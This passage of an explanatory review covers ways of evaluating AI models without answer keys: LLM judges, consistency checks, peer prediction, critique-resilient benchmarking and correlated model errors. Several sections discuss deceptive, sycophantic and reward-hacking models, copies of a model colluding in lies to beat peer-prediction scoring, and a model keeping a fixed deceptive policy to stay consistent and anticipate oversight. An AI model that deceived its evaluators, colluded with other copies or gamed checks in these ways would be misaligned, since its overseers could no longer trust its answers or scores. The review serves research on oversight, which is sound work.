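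The measured savings were mostly smaller than the limit. Dorner and colleagues calculated the best possible multiplier for several judges and models on MMLU. It was often far below 2, and exceeded 2 only when leading models judged the much weaker Llama 2 7B. On MT-Bench, with GPT-4 as the judge, it came close to 2 for some models but never reached it. Letting the judge give a probability instead of a verdict helped a little. With Llama 3.1 405B as the judge, the multiplier then slightly exceeded 2 for a model five points less accurate than the judge, but stayed below 2 for a more accurate one.

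Splitting the questions by subject might help if the judge is weak overall but strong in some subjects. But when GPT-4 judged two stronger models, the multiplier stayed below 2 in all 57 MMLU subjects.

The limit loosens when judging is easier than doing the task. If the judge makes half as many mistakes as the model, the multiplier can be as high as 4, and with a tenth as many it can reach 20. Much of scalable oversight aims for this situation, but the team still needs true labels to measure how many mistakes the judge makes. The limit also applies to human raters, so labels from crowdworkers who are less accurate than the model they rate can at best double the value of the experts' labels.

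#### Using knowledge of the judge's errors

The limit assumes that the team knows nothing about the judge beforehand. Shen, Balashankar and colleagues (2026), in *Robust LLM Evaluation with Boundedly Bad Judges*, try to gain precision by restricting how bad the judge can be. Their aim is to estimate how often a model fails, for instance by producing unsafe text. A judge flags some of the real failures (the true-positive rate, TPR) and some of the harmless answers (the false-positive rate, FPR). If θ is the failure rate, then

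share of answers flagged = θ · TPR + (1 − θ) · FPR.

The team could solve this for θ without any more true labels if it knew the judge's error rates. If the judge flags 14% of the answers, catches 80% of the failures and wrongly flags 5% of the harmless answers, the failure rate θ is (0.14 − 0.05)/(0.80 − 0.05) = 12%.

Human labels and judge verdicts would be worth much more together if the judge's error rates were known. With 100 human labels, 10,000 judge verdicts and a squared correlation of 0.5 between the two, the combined data is worth about 198 human labels if the error rates are unknown, just under twice the number collected. If the error rates are known exactly, it is worth about 5,100. These figures come from formulas that Shen and colleagues derive for large samples.

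Wrong error rates bias the estimate, though. If the judge in the example flags 8% of the harmless answers instead of the assumed 5%, the true failure rate is about 8%, not 12%. Shen and colleagues prove that no amount of data removes this bias. When failures are rare, a wrong false-positive rate biases the estimate most, because nearly all the answers are harmless. Slightly wrong error rates can still help if the team has very few labels, because the gain in precision then outweighs the bias.

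Shen and colleagues therefore replace the fixed values with ranges calculated from the human labels. For each of the judge's error rates, they calculate an interval that should contain the true value with 75% probability. They then look for the failure rate that best explains all the data while keeping the error rates inside these intervals, which narrow as the number of labels grows. The theory covers only fixed values, not ranges that come from the same labels as the estimate.

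The improvement was modest, with a mean squared error up to 9% lower than with the other methods, roughly what 10% more human labels would achieve. Splitting the answers by the judge's confidence and estimating error rates separately for each group increased the reduction to about 30% when labels were scarce. Knowing the error rates exactly would help much more, as expected, because the ranges for those rates come from the same few labels.

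In the main tests, the judge was also much larger than the model it evaluated. A Llama model with 70 billion parameters judged the safety of answers from a model with 7 billion, and one with 8 billion judged a toxicity classifier with half a billion. With superhuman AI, the judge would be weaker than the model it evaluates. A team could take narrower ranges from an older task that has an answer key, but it would then have to assume that the judge makes mistakes at the same rate on the new task. That assumption would probably be wrong, because a more capable model's work is harder to judge, and the team couldn't detect the error from the judge's verdicts alone.

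## Checking models for contradictions

The alarms in the previous section compare the verdicts of several judges, but a user with only one model can compare its answers with each other. *Evaluating Superhuman Models with Consistency Checks* (Fluri, Paleka and Tramèr, 2023) proposes this for models that are better at a task than any available person. Each check tests whether the model's answers satisfy a relation that any correct answers must satisfy, which makes it a form of metamorphic testing.

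For example, a team can't win the World Cup without getting through the group stage. If a model gives Argentina a 50% chance of winning and a 40% chance of getting through the group stage, at least one of the forecasts is wrong. The contradiction doesn't show which. Raising the second forecast to 50% or lowering the first to 40% would remove the contradiction, but the resulting forecasts could still be far from the truth.

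A model that never contradicts itself can still be inaccurate. *Consistency Checks for Language Model Forecasters* (Paleka, Sudhir et al., 2024) points out that a forecaster that answers 50% to every question never contradicts itself about an event and its opposite, or about two wordings of the same question. Passing a check is evidence of accuracy only if accurate models pass it more often than inaccurate ones, and researchers need true answers to find out whether they do.

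### Chess positions, forecasts and bail decisions

Chess engines have long been stronger than any person, but even amateurs know some rules that a correct evaluation must obey. Fluri and colleagues tested Leela Chess Zero, an open-source engine that rates positions from −1 (a loss) to 1 (a win). If a board has no pawns and nobody can castle, rotating or reflecting it doesn't change the game, so the rating shouldn't change. Exchanging White's and Black's positions shouldn't matter either. If a player has only one legal move, the rating should be the same before and after that move. The rating should also barely change when the engine plays the move it considers best.

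| Check | Positions tested | Ratings differ by more than 0.1 | By more than 0.5 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Rotating or reflecting the board | 200,000 | 6.1% | 0.09% |
| Playing the engine's recommended move | 400,000 | 2.6% | 0.03% |
| Playing the only legal move | 400,000 | 0.4% | 0.01% |
| Exchanging White and Black | 400,000 | 0.07% | under 0.01% |

Large contradictions are rare, but they can be serious. In one position from a master-level game, Leela estimated Black's chance of winning at 68% and recommended a rook move. After that move, its estimate fell to 0%, because the move was a blunder that allowed White to checkmate. Searching eight times as many positions before answering reduced the number of failures only by a factor of 3 to 6.6.

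These figures don't measure how often Leela is wrong, because the check finds nothing if Leela misjudges a position and all its rotations in the same way. They also depend on how researchers choose the positions. When a genetic algorithm searched for contradictions, 0.2 to 0.5% of boards had ratings that differed by more than 0.5, compared with 0.05% of randomly chosen boards at the same engine strength.

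Fluri and colleagues also asked GPT-3.5 and GPT-4 to forecast events, most of them years away. They scored each contradiction from 0 to 1 and called those above 0.2 strong. In another experiment, they told the models to write the opposite of each question and answer both together.

| Rule | GPT-3.5, strong violations | GPT-4 | GPT-4 told to consider the opposite |
|---|---|---|---|
| An event and its opposite add up to 100% | 52.6% | 10.9% | 2.9% |
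| Different wordings get the same forecast | 30.8% | 12.5% | 17.3% |
| Records and running totals never go backwards | 42.0% | 16.0% | – |
| Conditional probabilities obey Bayes' rule | 68.6% | 58.8% | 68.6% |

The instruction fixed most of the contradictions it targeted but didn't help GPT-4 with the other rules. Results for Bayes' rule appeared to get worse, but this may be chance, since there were only 51 sets of questions. Randomness in the models' output explains less than a fifth of the strong violations between different wordings of the same question.

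In the bail experiment, GPT-3.5 decided whether to release 1,560 real defendants. Fluri and colleagues then changed each criminal record to make it clearly better or worse. In 78 cases (5%), the model denied bail on the original record but granted it on a worse one. The low rate doesn't show that the other decisions were right. The researchers suspect that the model was applying simple rules to the few facts it had about each defendant, and simple rules tend to be consistent whether or not they are fair.

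### Does inconsistency predict forecasting errors?

Forecasts are a good test of consistency as a proxy for accuracy because researchers can measure consistency at once and accuracy later. Paleka and colleagues measure inconsistency by *arbitrage*, the guaranteed profit a trader could make from a forecaster's contradictions. They treat the forecasts as prices in a market where a trader can move the price of an event from p to p′. The trader then receives log p′ − log p dollars if the event happens and log(1 − p′) − log(1 − p) if it doesn't.

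Suppose a forecaster gives a candidate a 50% chance of winning and a 60% chance of not winning. The trader moves these prices to about 45% and 55%. If the candidate wins, the trader loses 10.7 cents on the first price and gains 11.7 cents on the second. If the candidate doesn't win, the trader gains 9.6 cents and loses 8.6. The profit is about one cent either way. For an event with forecast *a* and its opposite with forecast *b*, the largest guaranteed profit is

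−2 · log(√(a(1 − b)) + √((1 − a)b)).

The measure penalizes contradictions more heavily near 0 and 100%. Forecasts of 89% for an event and 1% for its opposite also add up to ten points less than 100%, but the profit is nearly six cents. The heavier penalty makes sense because the first forecast implies an 11% chance of the opposite event, eleven times the chance given by the second.

Paleka and colleagues tested eight language models, with and without written reasoning, on ten kinds of consistency check. They compared each forecaster's inconsistency with its Brier score, the average squared difference between its forecasts and the outcomes (counted as 1 or 0). A lower score is better, and a forecaster that always answers 50% scores 0.25. A positive correlation in the table means less consistent forecasters tended to make larger errors.

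| Measure | Questions from forecasting platforms | Questions from news articles |
|---|---|---|
| P(A) · P(B given A) = P(A and B) | 0.92 | 0.71 |
| An event and its opposite | 0.60 | −0.36 |
| Different wordings | 0.57 | 0.13 |
| All ten checks combined | 0.62 | 0.49 |
| For comparison, errors on the MMLU exam questions | 0.55 | 0.38 |

The combined measure predicted forecasting errors only slightly better than an ordinary exam did, so much of the correlation may reflect that better models are both more consistent and better at forecasting. A second measure, which compares each contradiction with what random sampling would produce, did better (0.85 and 0.66 for all checks combined). The check on conditional probabilities looks very good, but it is the best of ten, and identifying it required knowing the outcomes. The same few forecasters also answered both sets of questions. Even with a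 perfect correlation, the measure could show only which forecaster to prefer, not which of its forecasts to distrust.

Outside forecasting, consistency checks can reveal failures that accuracy scores don't show. *Controlled Reformulation Testing for Logical Consistency in Large Language Models* (2026) reports that GPT-5.4 and GPT-5.4-mini both answered 98.9% of the original questions correctly. But when the researchers reformulated the questions, GPT-5.4 stayed consistent on 86.6% of them and GPT-5.4-mini on only 60.3%.

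### Changes of mind that can be predicted

The checks so far compare answers to different questions. *Martingale Score* (He, Shirado and colleagues, 2025) examines how a model's answer to one question changes as it reasons. A rational reasoner should not be able to predict which way it will change its mind. If you expect to be 83% sure of something after thinking it over, you should already be 83% sure. Statisticians call this the martingale property.

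He and colleagues test for it with a regression over many questions:

final belief − initial belief = M · (initial belief) + constant + error.

The slope M is the Martingale Score. Suppose a model that starts at 80% ends at 83% on average, and one that starts at 20% ends at 17%. The score is then (0.03 − (−0.03)) / (0.8 − 0.2) = 0.1. A positive score means reasoning tends to push the model further in the direction it already leaned, which He and colleagues call belief entrenchment. GPT-4o estimated the beliefs from the written reasoning, and its estimates correlated with those of two human readers at 0.88 and 0.72.

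The researchers tested six models with three different instructions, and the scores below are averages per step of written reasoning.

| Questions | Average score | True answers available? |
|---|---|---|
| Future events from forecasting sites | 0.037 | Yes, later |
| Whether a conference accepted a paper, given its abstract and reviews | 0.086 | Yes, but noisy |
| Disputed opinions from the forum r/ChangeMyView | 0.103 | No |

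The score was positive in 51 of 54 combinations of model, instruction and type of question. In forecasting, combinations with scores further from zero had worse Brier scores. Those with a score near zero did slightly better than always answering 50%, while those around 0.04 did worse. On the conference papers, He and colleagues did not establish a link between the score and accuracy. They attribute this to noise in acceptance decisions, which is plausible. But forecasting is then the only domain where the score has been shown to track accuracy, and the answers to forecasting questions eventually become known.

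The score can also mislead in both directions. A model that ignores all evidence and never changes its mind gets a perfect zero. If 95% of the events that a model first rates 80% likely do happen, good reasoning should raise its forecasts on average, so the score would be positive even though the model was becoming more accurate. A user would need the outcomes to tell such initial caution from entrenchment.

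### Training models to be consistent

Making a forecaster more consistent may not improve its forecasts, even if consistent forecasters tend to be better. Paleka and colleagues tried this with GPT-4o-mini. Their system generated related questions, found the consistent prices that a trader would choose, and used these as its forecasts. It became more consistent on the checks it used but did not reliably improve on other checks or forecast better.

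Yuan, Alur and colleagues (2026), in *Logically Consistent Accurate Forecasts*, had more success. For each question, they generated several related ones and collected GPT-5.1's forecasts and reasoning for all of them. They then trained a smaller Qwen model to read everything together and produce new forecasts. The training rewarded accuracy on questions with known outcomes, consistency across related questions, and staying close to the original forecasts. On 1,587 later questions, the Brier score fell by 9.3%. By leaving out parts of the method, the researchers could see where the improvement came from:

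| Method | Change in Brier score | Change in violations of rules that probabilities add up to 100% |
|---|---|---|
| Full method | −9.3% | −86% |
| Without the reward for consistency | −9.7% | −52% |
| Without GPT-5.1's reasoning | −2.7% | −82% |
| Smallest change that removes all contradictions | −2.8% | −100% |
| GPT-5.1 told to remove all contradictions | +4.0% | −100% |

Accuracy and consistency both rose, but the reward for consistency did not measurably improve accuracy. Most of the gain depended on GPT-5.1's reasoning, and the training used true outcomes. When GPT-5.1 removed every contradiction by itself, its forecasts got worse.

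Changing contradictory forecasts by the smallest amount that makes them consistent always reduces their total squared error, though it can make individual forecasts worse. Suppose a forecaster gives a candidate a 40% chance of winning by at least 1% of the vote and a 50% chance of winning by at least 5%. The smallest change that makes these consistent sets both to 45%. Yuan and colleagues point out that if the true probabilities are 40% and 30%, this spoils a correct forecast. Even so, the total squared error falls from 0.04 to 0.025. As in the misfit theorem, this follows from geometry. Consistent forecasts form a convex set, and this time the true probabilities must be in the set, because they cannot contradict each other. The total squared error therefore falls by at least the squared size of the change, which is 0.05² + 0.05² = 0.005 here. This guarantee requires no labels, but it applies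 only to the total over all the related questions, and the method cannot improve forecasts that are wrong but consistent.

Results from other tasks are mixed. *Improving Consistency in Retrieval-Augmented Systems with Group Similarity Rewards* (2025) describes a system that looks up documents before it answers. Training it only for consistency raised its accuracy on one set of trivia questions, but on another set its accuracy was 59% with the training and 61% without it. *Do explanations generalize across large reasoning models?* (2026) tested whether several models reach the same answer when they read another model's reasoning. After two models were trained with reinforcement learning on medical calculations, the models that read their reasoning agreed with each other more often in both cases, but answered correctly more often in only one.

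Andrews (2026) reports in *Revealed Rationality* that, in a 2025 study, Chandak and colleagues trained a model on the outcomes of forecasts, and its arbitrage violations fell although nobody had trained it to be consistent. Training for accuracy may therefore improve consistency more readily than the reverse. If so, we can't use a correlation between the two in ordinary models to predict what will happen when developers train for consistency.

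#### Which answer gives way

Training can remove a contradiction by changing either side. *Self-CTRL* (2026) trains a model's behavior to match its stated rules. If the stated rule is to refuse a request but the model complies, training may make the model refuse or make its stated rule more permissive, and both count as success. *Aligning Judge Models to Be Logically Consistent Multi-Rule Interpreters* (2026) holds one side constant. It rewards a judge model that applies several rules at once for agreeing with its earlier answers about each rule separately, so if those answers were wrong, the judge is trained to repeat the errors.

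*Consistency Training Can Entrench Misalignment* shows that making a model more consistent can make it less safe. Researchers at the UK AI Security Institute planted faults in open models and then applied seven kinds of consistency training. One method trains a model to have the same internal activations whether or not the prompt contains a cue that triggers the fault. It reduced reward hacking by 55 percentage points on average but raised sycophancy by 19 points. The models were often sycophantic even without the cue, so the training made them copy that behavior.

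Some methods train a model on its own selected or revised answers to make it more consistent. A control that trained models on their own most likely answers, without selecting for consistency, reduced reward hacking about as often as these methods and did not increase sycophancy. Consistency was therefore not needed to reduce reward hacking, and it apparently caused the increase in sycophancy. That increase nearly disappeared in Llama models that had already been trained to follow instructions, so developers may be able to avoid it by fixing faults like sycophancy before training for consistency.

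### Consistent falsehoods and consistent deception

Andrews bases a label-free penalty for contradictions on a theorem by Bruno de Finetti. The theorem states that nobody can construct a set of bets that is certain to profit from a forecaster's probabilities if and only if some probability distribution fits them all. That distribution doesn't have to be accurate, so a forecaster in a desert town who gives rain a 90% chance and dry weather a 10% chance every day is consistent but nearly always wrong. Further consistency checks on the same answers can't reveal the error, because the theorem already covers all of them.

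Paleka and colleagues reply that passing many different kinds of check should be difficult without a consistent model of the world. Their correlations give this some support, at least for forecasters not trained on the checks. But a consistent model of the world can still be false. *Position* (Pres, Li and colleagues, 2026) argues that developers should train for consistency much more widely, and recommends combining it with training on known answers. This rules out the many falsehoods that conflict with those answers, but not those that affect only the questions nobody can check.

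A deceptive model is harder to deal with because it may try to be consistent. Fluri and colleagues hope that checks could expose lies, assuming that it is easier to be consistent when telling the truth. Pres and colleagues expect deception to become harder to sustain as checks cover more situations. This is reasonable for improvised lies, because a user can raise the same matter in separate conversations, where the model can't see its earlier answers. However, a model with a fixed policy, such as always giving the answer its supervisors expect, would not need to see its earlier answers to stay consistent.

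None of these studies tested a model trying to deceive its examiners. The closest evidence is discouraging, because consistency training strengthened sycophancy, which is also a fixed policy. The UK researchers expect scheming to be a coherent fault of the same kind. Pres and colleagues concede that strong pressure to be consistent might lead a model to form a stable picture of itself, which could help it anticipate oversight. They still think a model trained to describe its own behavior accurately would be easier to oversee and might even report an intention to deceive. They can point to an earlier study in which a model reported its own misalignment.

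### Checks that become training targets

Once developers train a model to pass a check, passing it is weaker evidence of anything else. Paleka and colleagues warn of this, and their own system is an example. The Martingale Score paper (He et al.) suggests using the score as a training target to find out how robust it is. If training lowered both the score and the forecasting error, that would be new evidence for the score, but a model could also lower its score by learning never to revise its predictions.

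One remedy is to keep some checks out of training. Paleka and colleagues also propose an adversary that keeps inventing checks the model is likely to fail, and Andrews suggests something similar. The GPT-4o-mini results offer some support for holding checks back. The system improved on the checks it had used but not reliably on the others, so a user could have suspected, years before any forecast came due, that the improvement was superficial. Even if the system had passed the other checks, the user would have had to wait for the outcomes to learn whether it forecast any better.

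## Scoring models by other models' answers and criticisms

Since consistency checks miss consistent errors, a supervisor without an answer key might ask a second model to judge the answers, but a weak judge is easy to fool. Economists have studied the similar problem of getting honest answers from people when nobody can check them. One of their solutions, *peer prediction*, scores an answer by how much it helps an observer predict other participants' answers. *Truthfulness Despite Weak Supervision* (Qiu, Carroll and Allen, 2026) adapts peer prediction to language models.

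### Peer prediction

Qiu and colleagues introduce the idea in their conference slides with a puzzle. How many times does a circle of radius 1 turn when it rolls once around the outside of a circle of radius 3? The correct answer is 4, not the obvious 3, because going around the large circle adds one turn. Someone who knows that the answer is 4 can guess that others will say 3, but someone who says 3 probably won't guess that anyone will say 4. An observer who can't do the mathematics could therefore identify the better-informed person by asking everyone to predict the others' answers.

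People could cheat by making honest predictions and giving random answers, which nobody can predict. In the version for language models, a separate model therefore makes the predictions. Each round has three roles:

- The *source* is the participant whose answer receives the score.
- The *target* is another participant, who has answered the same question.
- The *expert* predicts the target's answer, once without seeing the source's answer and once with it. Despite the name, it can be much weaker than the participants.

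The source earns

score = log Pr(target's answer given source's answer) − log Pr(target's answer).

If the expert gives the target's answer a probability of 0.25 before reading the source's answer and 0.50 after, the source earns log 2, or about 0.69. If the probability falls to 0.125 instead, the source loses 0.69. The participants take turns as source and target, and each one's final score is its average as a source, computed without true labels.

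#### Why honesty pays

Take yes-or-no questions on which both answers are equally common. Suppose an honest source and an honest target agree 80% of the time, and the expert knows this. The source then earns, on average,

0.8 · log(0.8/0.5) + 0.2 · log(0.2/0.5) = 0.19.

If the source always says the opposite of what it believes and the expert assumes the source is honest, the two weights swap and the average falls to −0.64.

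Qiu and colleagues state the general result as a theorem, which extends earlier work by Schoenebeck and Yu. It assumes that all participants and experts share a prior, meaning they start with the same probabilities for every combination of answers. Honest reporting is then an equilibrium, so no participant can expect a higher score by changing its own answers while the others stay honest, and no other equilibrium gives a higher expected score. The average honest score equals the mutual information between two participants' answers, and distorting an answer can't add information to it.

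Another equilibrium can give equally high scores, though. If every participant swaps "yes" and "no" and the expert expects this, everyone again scores 0.19. "Honest" also means only that participants report what they believe. The two in the example would get the same scores whether they agree 80% of the time because they know the truth or because they share a misconception.

Models trained on different data won't share a prior. A second theorem covers priors that differ by a limited amount, provided they are independent draws from one distribution. With enough participants and experts, a participant can gain at most a small amount ε by being dishonest. This guarantee requires large groups. If one answer changes the probability of another by a factor of at most 2.7, and priors differ by no more than the same factor, the formula gives about 1,500 participants and as many experts for a question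 with four options, an ε of 0.1 and 95% confidence. Smaller groups may also work, but the theorem doesn't cover them, and the experiments used only a handful of models.

#### Results with weak experts

To test the score as a training signal, Qiu and colleagues first made an 8-billion-parameter Llama model deceptive by training it on 50,000 deceptive answers. They then trained it to prefer high-scoring answers to low-scoring ones, using a 135-million-parameter model as the only expert. This restored most of the lost accuracy and worked better than training on the verdicts of a 7-billion-parameter judge. Four copies of Llama wrote the scored answers, and only one was told to deceive, so most of the answers were honest. The same training had little effect on an ordinary Llama model, which suggests that the method is better at undoing deception than at making a normal model more accurate.

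Other experiments tested whether the score separates honest from deceptive copies of the same model. Judge models did worse than chance when the deceptive models were 5 to 20 times their size. Peer prediction still worked when the participants were more than 100 times larger than the expert, and resistance to deception tended to increase with the difference in size. Qiu and colleagues explain this by comparing the expert to a juror. A capable juror can work out much of the answer alone, but a weak juror depends on testimony, so an honest witness helps the weak juror more and a dishonest one does more harm.

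The trend has many exceptions. In contests between one honest and one deceptive copy of a model, the honest copy scored higher on 44% to 81% of questions, depending on the models. A Qwen expert with 7 billion parameters performed about the same as much smaller ones.

In most of these experiments, the deceptive models were instructed to give false but convincing answers. Qiu and colleagues also tested a model that was trained on human approval and had learned from this to mislead people, and they found a similar trend. This kind of deception is closer to what worries alignment researchers, but the result comes from only one model.

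Detecting instructed lies is also not the same as detecting mistakes. The next table shows how strongly each method's scores correlated with whether an answer was correct:

| Size of expert or judge (billions of parameters) | Peer prediction | Judge model |
|---|---|---|
| 0.135 | 0.10 | 0.04 |
| 0.5 | 0.19 | −0.02 |
| 1 | 0.05 | 0.12 |
| 3 | −0.04 | 0.19 |
| 7 | −0.16 | 0.24 |

With the largest expert, wrong answers tended to score higher than right ones. The correlation between average score and average accuracy across topics also varied by subject, from 0.80 in mathematics to 0.02 in the humanities and −0.56 in general knowledge.

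Qiu and colleagues computed the scores without true labels, which they used only to validate the method. But they advise users to choose an expert by trying several on tasks with known answers, so the method still needs labels for choosing its settings. A bad choice can reverse the sign of the result.

#### Collusion

Both theorems cover a participant who lies while the others are honest, but not participants that lie together. In one experiment with four copies of Llama and a 7-billion-parameter expert, honest copies scored higher when one of the four was deceptive, but deceptive copies scored higher when two or three were. With a 0.36-billion-parameter expert, honest copies still scored higher when two were deceptive, and the results were mixed when three were. Models may not need to communicate to collude, because copies of one model with the same hidden aim could lie in the same way.

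Another problem is that knowledge only one participant has doesn't help the expert predict anyone else's answer, so revealing it earns nothing. A superhuman AI's most valuable knowledge might be of this kind. In their slides, Qiu and colleagues suggest using large, diverse groups to address both problems, but they describe this as a heuristic rather than a robust solution.

### Answers that survive criticism

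Peer prediction gives a supervisor a number but no reason to believe it. Marro, Yu and colleagues (2026), in *Benchmarking at the Edge of Comprehension*, ask models for reasons that a person can check. Even if nobody can confirm that a 50-page proof is right, a person can often confirm that a particular step is wrong if somebody points it out. An answer is *critique-resilient* if a given set of critics, within a fixed budget, fails to point out an error that a verifier confirms. Critique-resilient benchmarking treats such answers as correct.

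The procedure has three stages:

1. A model writes a question and answers it. All the other models look for faults in both, and a single upheld criticism removes the question.
2. Each of the other models answers the question. The question's author either accepts the answer or criticizes it, for instance by giving a counterexample or identifying a gap that makes the answer impossible to check.
3. The two models can debate the criticism for up to five turns each, and the remaining models vote on it. A unanimous verdict stands. Otherwise a person decides, looking only at the disputed claim and the debate about it.

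Marro and colleagues ran this method with eight models, from GPT-3.5 to GPT-5.2, on 44 areas of mathematics. The models that wrote the questions accepted 1,201 answers and criticized 618. Only 44 of these disputes had to be settled by people, who had master's degrees or doctorates in mathematics or computer science, could use any tool, including language models, and spent about 90 hours on labeling. This took much less human work than checking every answer would, but only because the method trusts the models. Of the 1,226 answers that counted as correct, 1,201 did so because the model that wrote the question raised no objection.

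As in metamorphic testing, a failure is therefore stronger evidence than a pass, since an accepted answer might only have had a weak critic.

#### From disputes to a ranking

A model that happens to face easy questions will survive more often, so Marro and colleagues estimate the strength of the models and the difficulty of the questions together. They use a Bradley-Terry model, a standard way of turning wins and losses into ratings:

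P(answer survives) = 1 / (1 + e^(θ − β)),

where β is the answering model's strength and θ is the question's difficulty. If they are equal, the answer survives half the time. If β is one point higher, it survives 73% of the time.

The resulting ranking had correlations of 0.82 to 0.85 with scores on three mathematics competitions that have answer keys. But the eight models form two very different groups, which makes a high correlation easy to get. On the 2025 AIME, four scored 89 to 96% and the other four 6 to 20%. A ranking that put each model in the right group and then ordered the models within each group at random would have an average correlation of 0.76. The experiment shows that the method can tell strong models from weak ones, but it provides little evidence about whether the method can rank the strong ones, which a benchmark for superhuman models would have to do.

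Marro and colleagues also replaced the human adjudicators with models, including GPT-3.5, and the ranking hardly changed. They see this as a sign that people could adjudicate between models more capable than themselves. But people had settled only a few dozen disputes, and the ranking was based on 1,897 results, so replacing the human adjudicators could not have changed it much.

Better support comes from comparing critics with GPT-5.4, which was stronger than all eight models and whose judgments were treated as correct. By that standard, GPT-3.5 answered only 16% of questions correctly, but 95% of its verdicts on criticisms were right. This suggests that finding or recognizing an error is much easier than avoiding one, although the comparison can't reveal errors that GPT-5.4 also misses.

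The method also has limits that don't depend on the choice of critics. It only works in subjects where wrong answers contain errors that someone can point to and check. Mathematics and programming often qualify, but Marro and colleagues warn against applying the method to areas such as ethics or policy. They also note that models might learn to make errors that a verifier with limited time can't confirm.

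### Unsolved questions

Marro and colleagues had models write questions that the models could answer themselves. *UQ* (Nie, Liu and colleagues, 2025) instead uses 500 unanswered questions that people asked on the Stack Exchange websites, ranging from mathematics to identifying a half-remembered science fiction novel. Since there is no answer key, language models called *validators* screen the proposed answers, and people check those that pass.

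A typical validator first guesses the question from the answer and compares this guess with the real question, then checks facts and logic, and finally judges whether the answer is correct. It runs each test three times, and the answer has to pass every time. The aim is to reject wrong answers so that people have fewer to read, not to prove that the remaining ones are right.

Nie and colleagues had to develop the validators on questions with known answers, so they used Humanity's Last Exam, a collection of very hard exam questions. In the main test, 65 of 500 answers were correct. The most precise validator, which required two models to agree, passed 40 answers, of which 16 were correct. This raised the share of correct answers from 13% to 40%, but the validator also rejected 49 correct answers. Its overall accuracy was 85.4%, slightly below the 87% that a validator would get by rejecting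 every answer.

The validators passed at least one model's answer for 144 of the 500 unsolved questions. People checked 91 of these questions and found correct answers to 10. This 11% is well below the 40% in the test, but the two aren't directly comparable, partly because wrong answers are easier to recognize and so made up more of those that people could check. Many of the wrong answers cited nonexistent works, and the validators had missed this. The project's website, UQ's *About Unsolved Questions*, still listed 10 solved questions in mid-2026, but it had evaluated only nine models.

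Validators that misjudge individual answers can also misrank models. Nie and colleagues had six validators rank five models on the exam questions, and four of the models each came first under at least one validator. Only the strongest validator's ranking matched the true one, and the researchers needed the answer key to confirm this. They therefore advise against using validators alone to build leaderboards, and UQ ranks models by the number of solutions that people have verified.

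Epoch AI's *Open Problems* avoids this difficulty by choosing unsolved mathematical problems for which a computer program can check a proposed solution.

### Models make the same mistakes

All these methods work better if the models involved make different mistakes. Goel, Strüber and colleagues (2025), in *Great Models Think Alike and this Undermines AI Oversight*, measure how far two models agree beyond what their accuracies would explain:

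similarity = (observed agreement − chance agreement) / (1 − chance agreement).

On yes-or-no questions, two models that are each 80% accurate and make independent mistakes agree 0.8² + 0.2² = 68% of the time. If two models with that accuracy agree 84% of the time, their similarity is (0.84 − 0.68)/(1 − 0.68) = 0.5. The full version of the metric also uses the probabilities the models assign to each option, and counts two different wrong answers as a disagreement.

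Goel and colleagues compared 130 models and found that more capable ones make more similar mistakes, even when they come from different developers. They also found that judge models give higher scores to models similar to themselves. For example, a large Qwen judge marked 71% of a small Qwen model's answers as correct and 67% of a larger Llama model's. On the multiple-choice version of the questions, however, the Llama model was more accurate, scoring 51% to the small Qwen model's 41%. The bias remained for all nine judges after the researchers controlled for accuracy.

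Later studies found the same tendency in other settings. *Correlated Errors in Large Language Models* (Kim, Garg and colleagues, 2025) examined questions that two models both got wrong. On one leaderboard with 71 models, pairs chose the same wrong answer 60% of the time, compared with 33% if they had picked wrong options at random. Some excess agreement is expected because some wrong options are more tempting than others. But more accurate models agreed more, even after the researchers accounted for shared developers. In *The Oracle's Fingerprint* (2026), the forecasting errors of GPT-4o, Claude and Gemini had an average correlation of 0.77, while human forecasters' errors typically have correlations of 0.1 to 0.3.

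The loss of information can be expressed as a number of independent votes. If *k* judges' errors have an average correlation of ρ, they are worth

k / (1 + (k − 1)ρ)

independent judges. *Nine Judges, Two Effective Votes* (2026) found a correlation of 0.39 among nine models, which makes them worth 2.2. Adding more judges of the same kind would hardly help, because the formula never exceeds 1/ρ, or 2.6. All nine models were wrong on 5.1% of the items, where independent errors would have produced less than one such item in total. *Agreement Overstates Evidence* (2026) found that ten judges were worth 3.5, and that using different model families, prompts or training seeds did not eliminate the shared errors.

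#### The effect on each method

In peer prediction, a source that repeats a common misconception helps the expert predict the answers of other participants who hold it, so the score rewards the misconception. The effect resembles collusion without any intent to deceive. Similar training data also casts doubt on the second theorem's assumption that priors are drawn independently. Qiu and colleagues addressed part of this worry by repeating their tests with participants from different model families, and with equal numbers of honest and deceptive participants. The trends persisted, so the method does more than reward agreement with the majority. But these tests used lies, which by definition vary more between models than shared misconceptions do.

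Critique-resilient benchmarking is less reliable when critics tend to miss the same errors. Suppose seven critics each miss a certain kind of error 30% of the time. If they do so independently, all seven miss it about once in 4,600 cases. If their misses overlap so much that they are only as effective as two independent critics, all seven miss it in about 9% of cases. Marro and colleagues looked for missed errors by checking whether answers that had survived criticism contradicted other surviving answers to the same question. They found contradictions in 4.2% of pairs overall, in 14 to 18% of pairs involving GPT-3.5, and in less than 0.5% of pairs of leading models. They take this to mean that fewer errors go undetected as models improve. It could also mean that leading models give the same wrong answers, which wouldn't contradict each other.

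This method has an advantage over voting, because one critic with a different blind spot can catch an error that the other models missed. A valid counterexample refutes an answer no matter how many models accepted it, whereas a lone dissenter in a vote loses even when right. Researchers can also run new critics on old answers at any time.

UQ's validators have a similar problem with shared errors. Nie and colleagues found that simple validators overrated answers from their own model or a related one. The three-stage procedure removed most of this bias on the exam questions, but it couldn't supply knowledge that all the validators lacked. The made-up references passed because the validators didn't look them up.

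### Rankings and absolute scores

Peer prediction can show which of two models is better, but not how often either is wrong. Its scores depend on the expert and the other participants, and no score corresponds to a particular accuracy. Qiu and colleagues consider rankings useful enough, since developers often need to know whether a new version improves on the last one or has only become better at deceiving its evaluators. They add that many comparisons could produce ratings like those of chess players. But chess ratings are also relative, because they predict who will win, not how many of a player's moves are mistakes.

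The Bradley-Terry ratings have the same limitation. Adding one point to every model's strength and every question's difficulty leaves the predictions unchanged, so Marro and colleagues set the average strength to zero. If all models improved equally and wrote correspondingly harder questions, their ratings would stay the same.

For the company with the AI code reviewer, a ranking could help choose between two candidates, but it couldn't show whether the better one approves one unsafe change in a thousand or one in ten. The company could include a third model whose error rate it knew, but it would have learned that rate from an answer key, probably on easier changes. Even the ranking may be wrong if a model supplies the verdicts. Kim and colleagues found that judges overrate models less accurate than themselves and underrate more accurate ones. This bias works against the models a weak supervisor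 most needs to recognize.

Criticism can provide one absolute figure, a maximum for accuracy. If critics find genuine errors in 30 of 100 answers, at most 70 are right, even if the critics missed other errors. Like the logical alarms for disagreeing judges, this method gives no minimum. The number of solved questions in UQ does give a minimum for what models can do, but it comes from the people who checked the answers, not from the validators.

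## Tests whose verdict does not need a more capable evaluator

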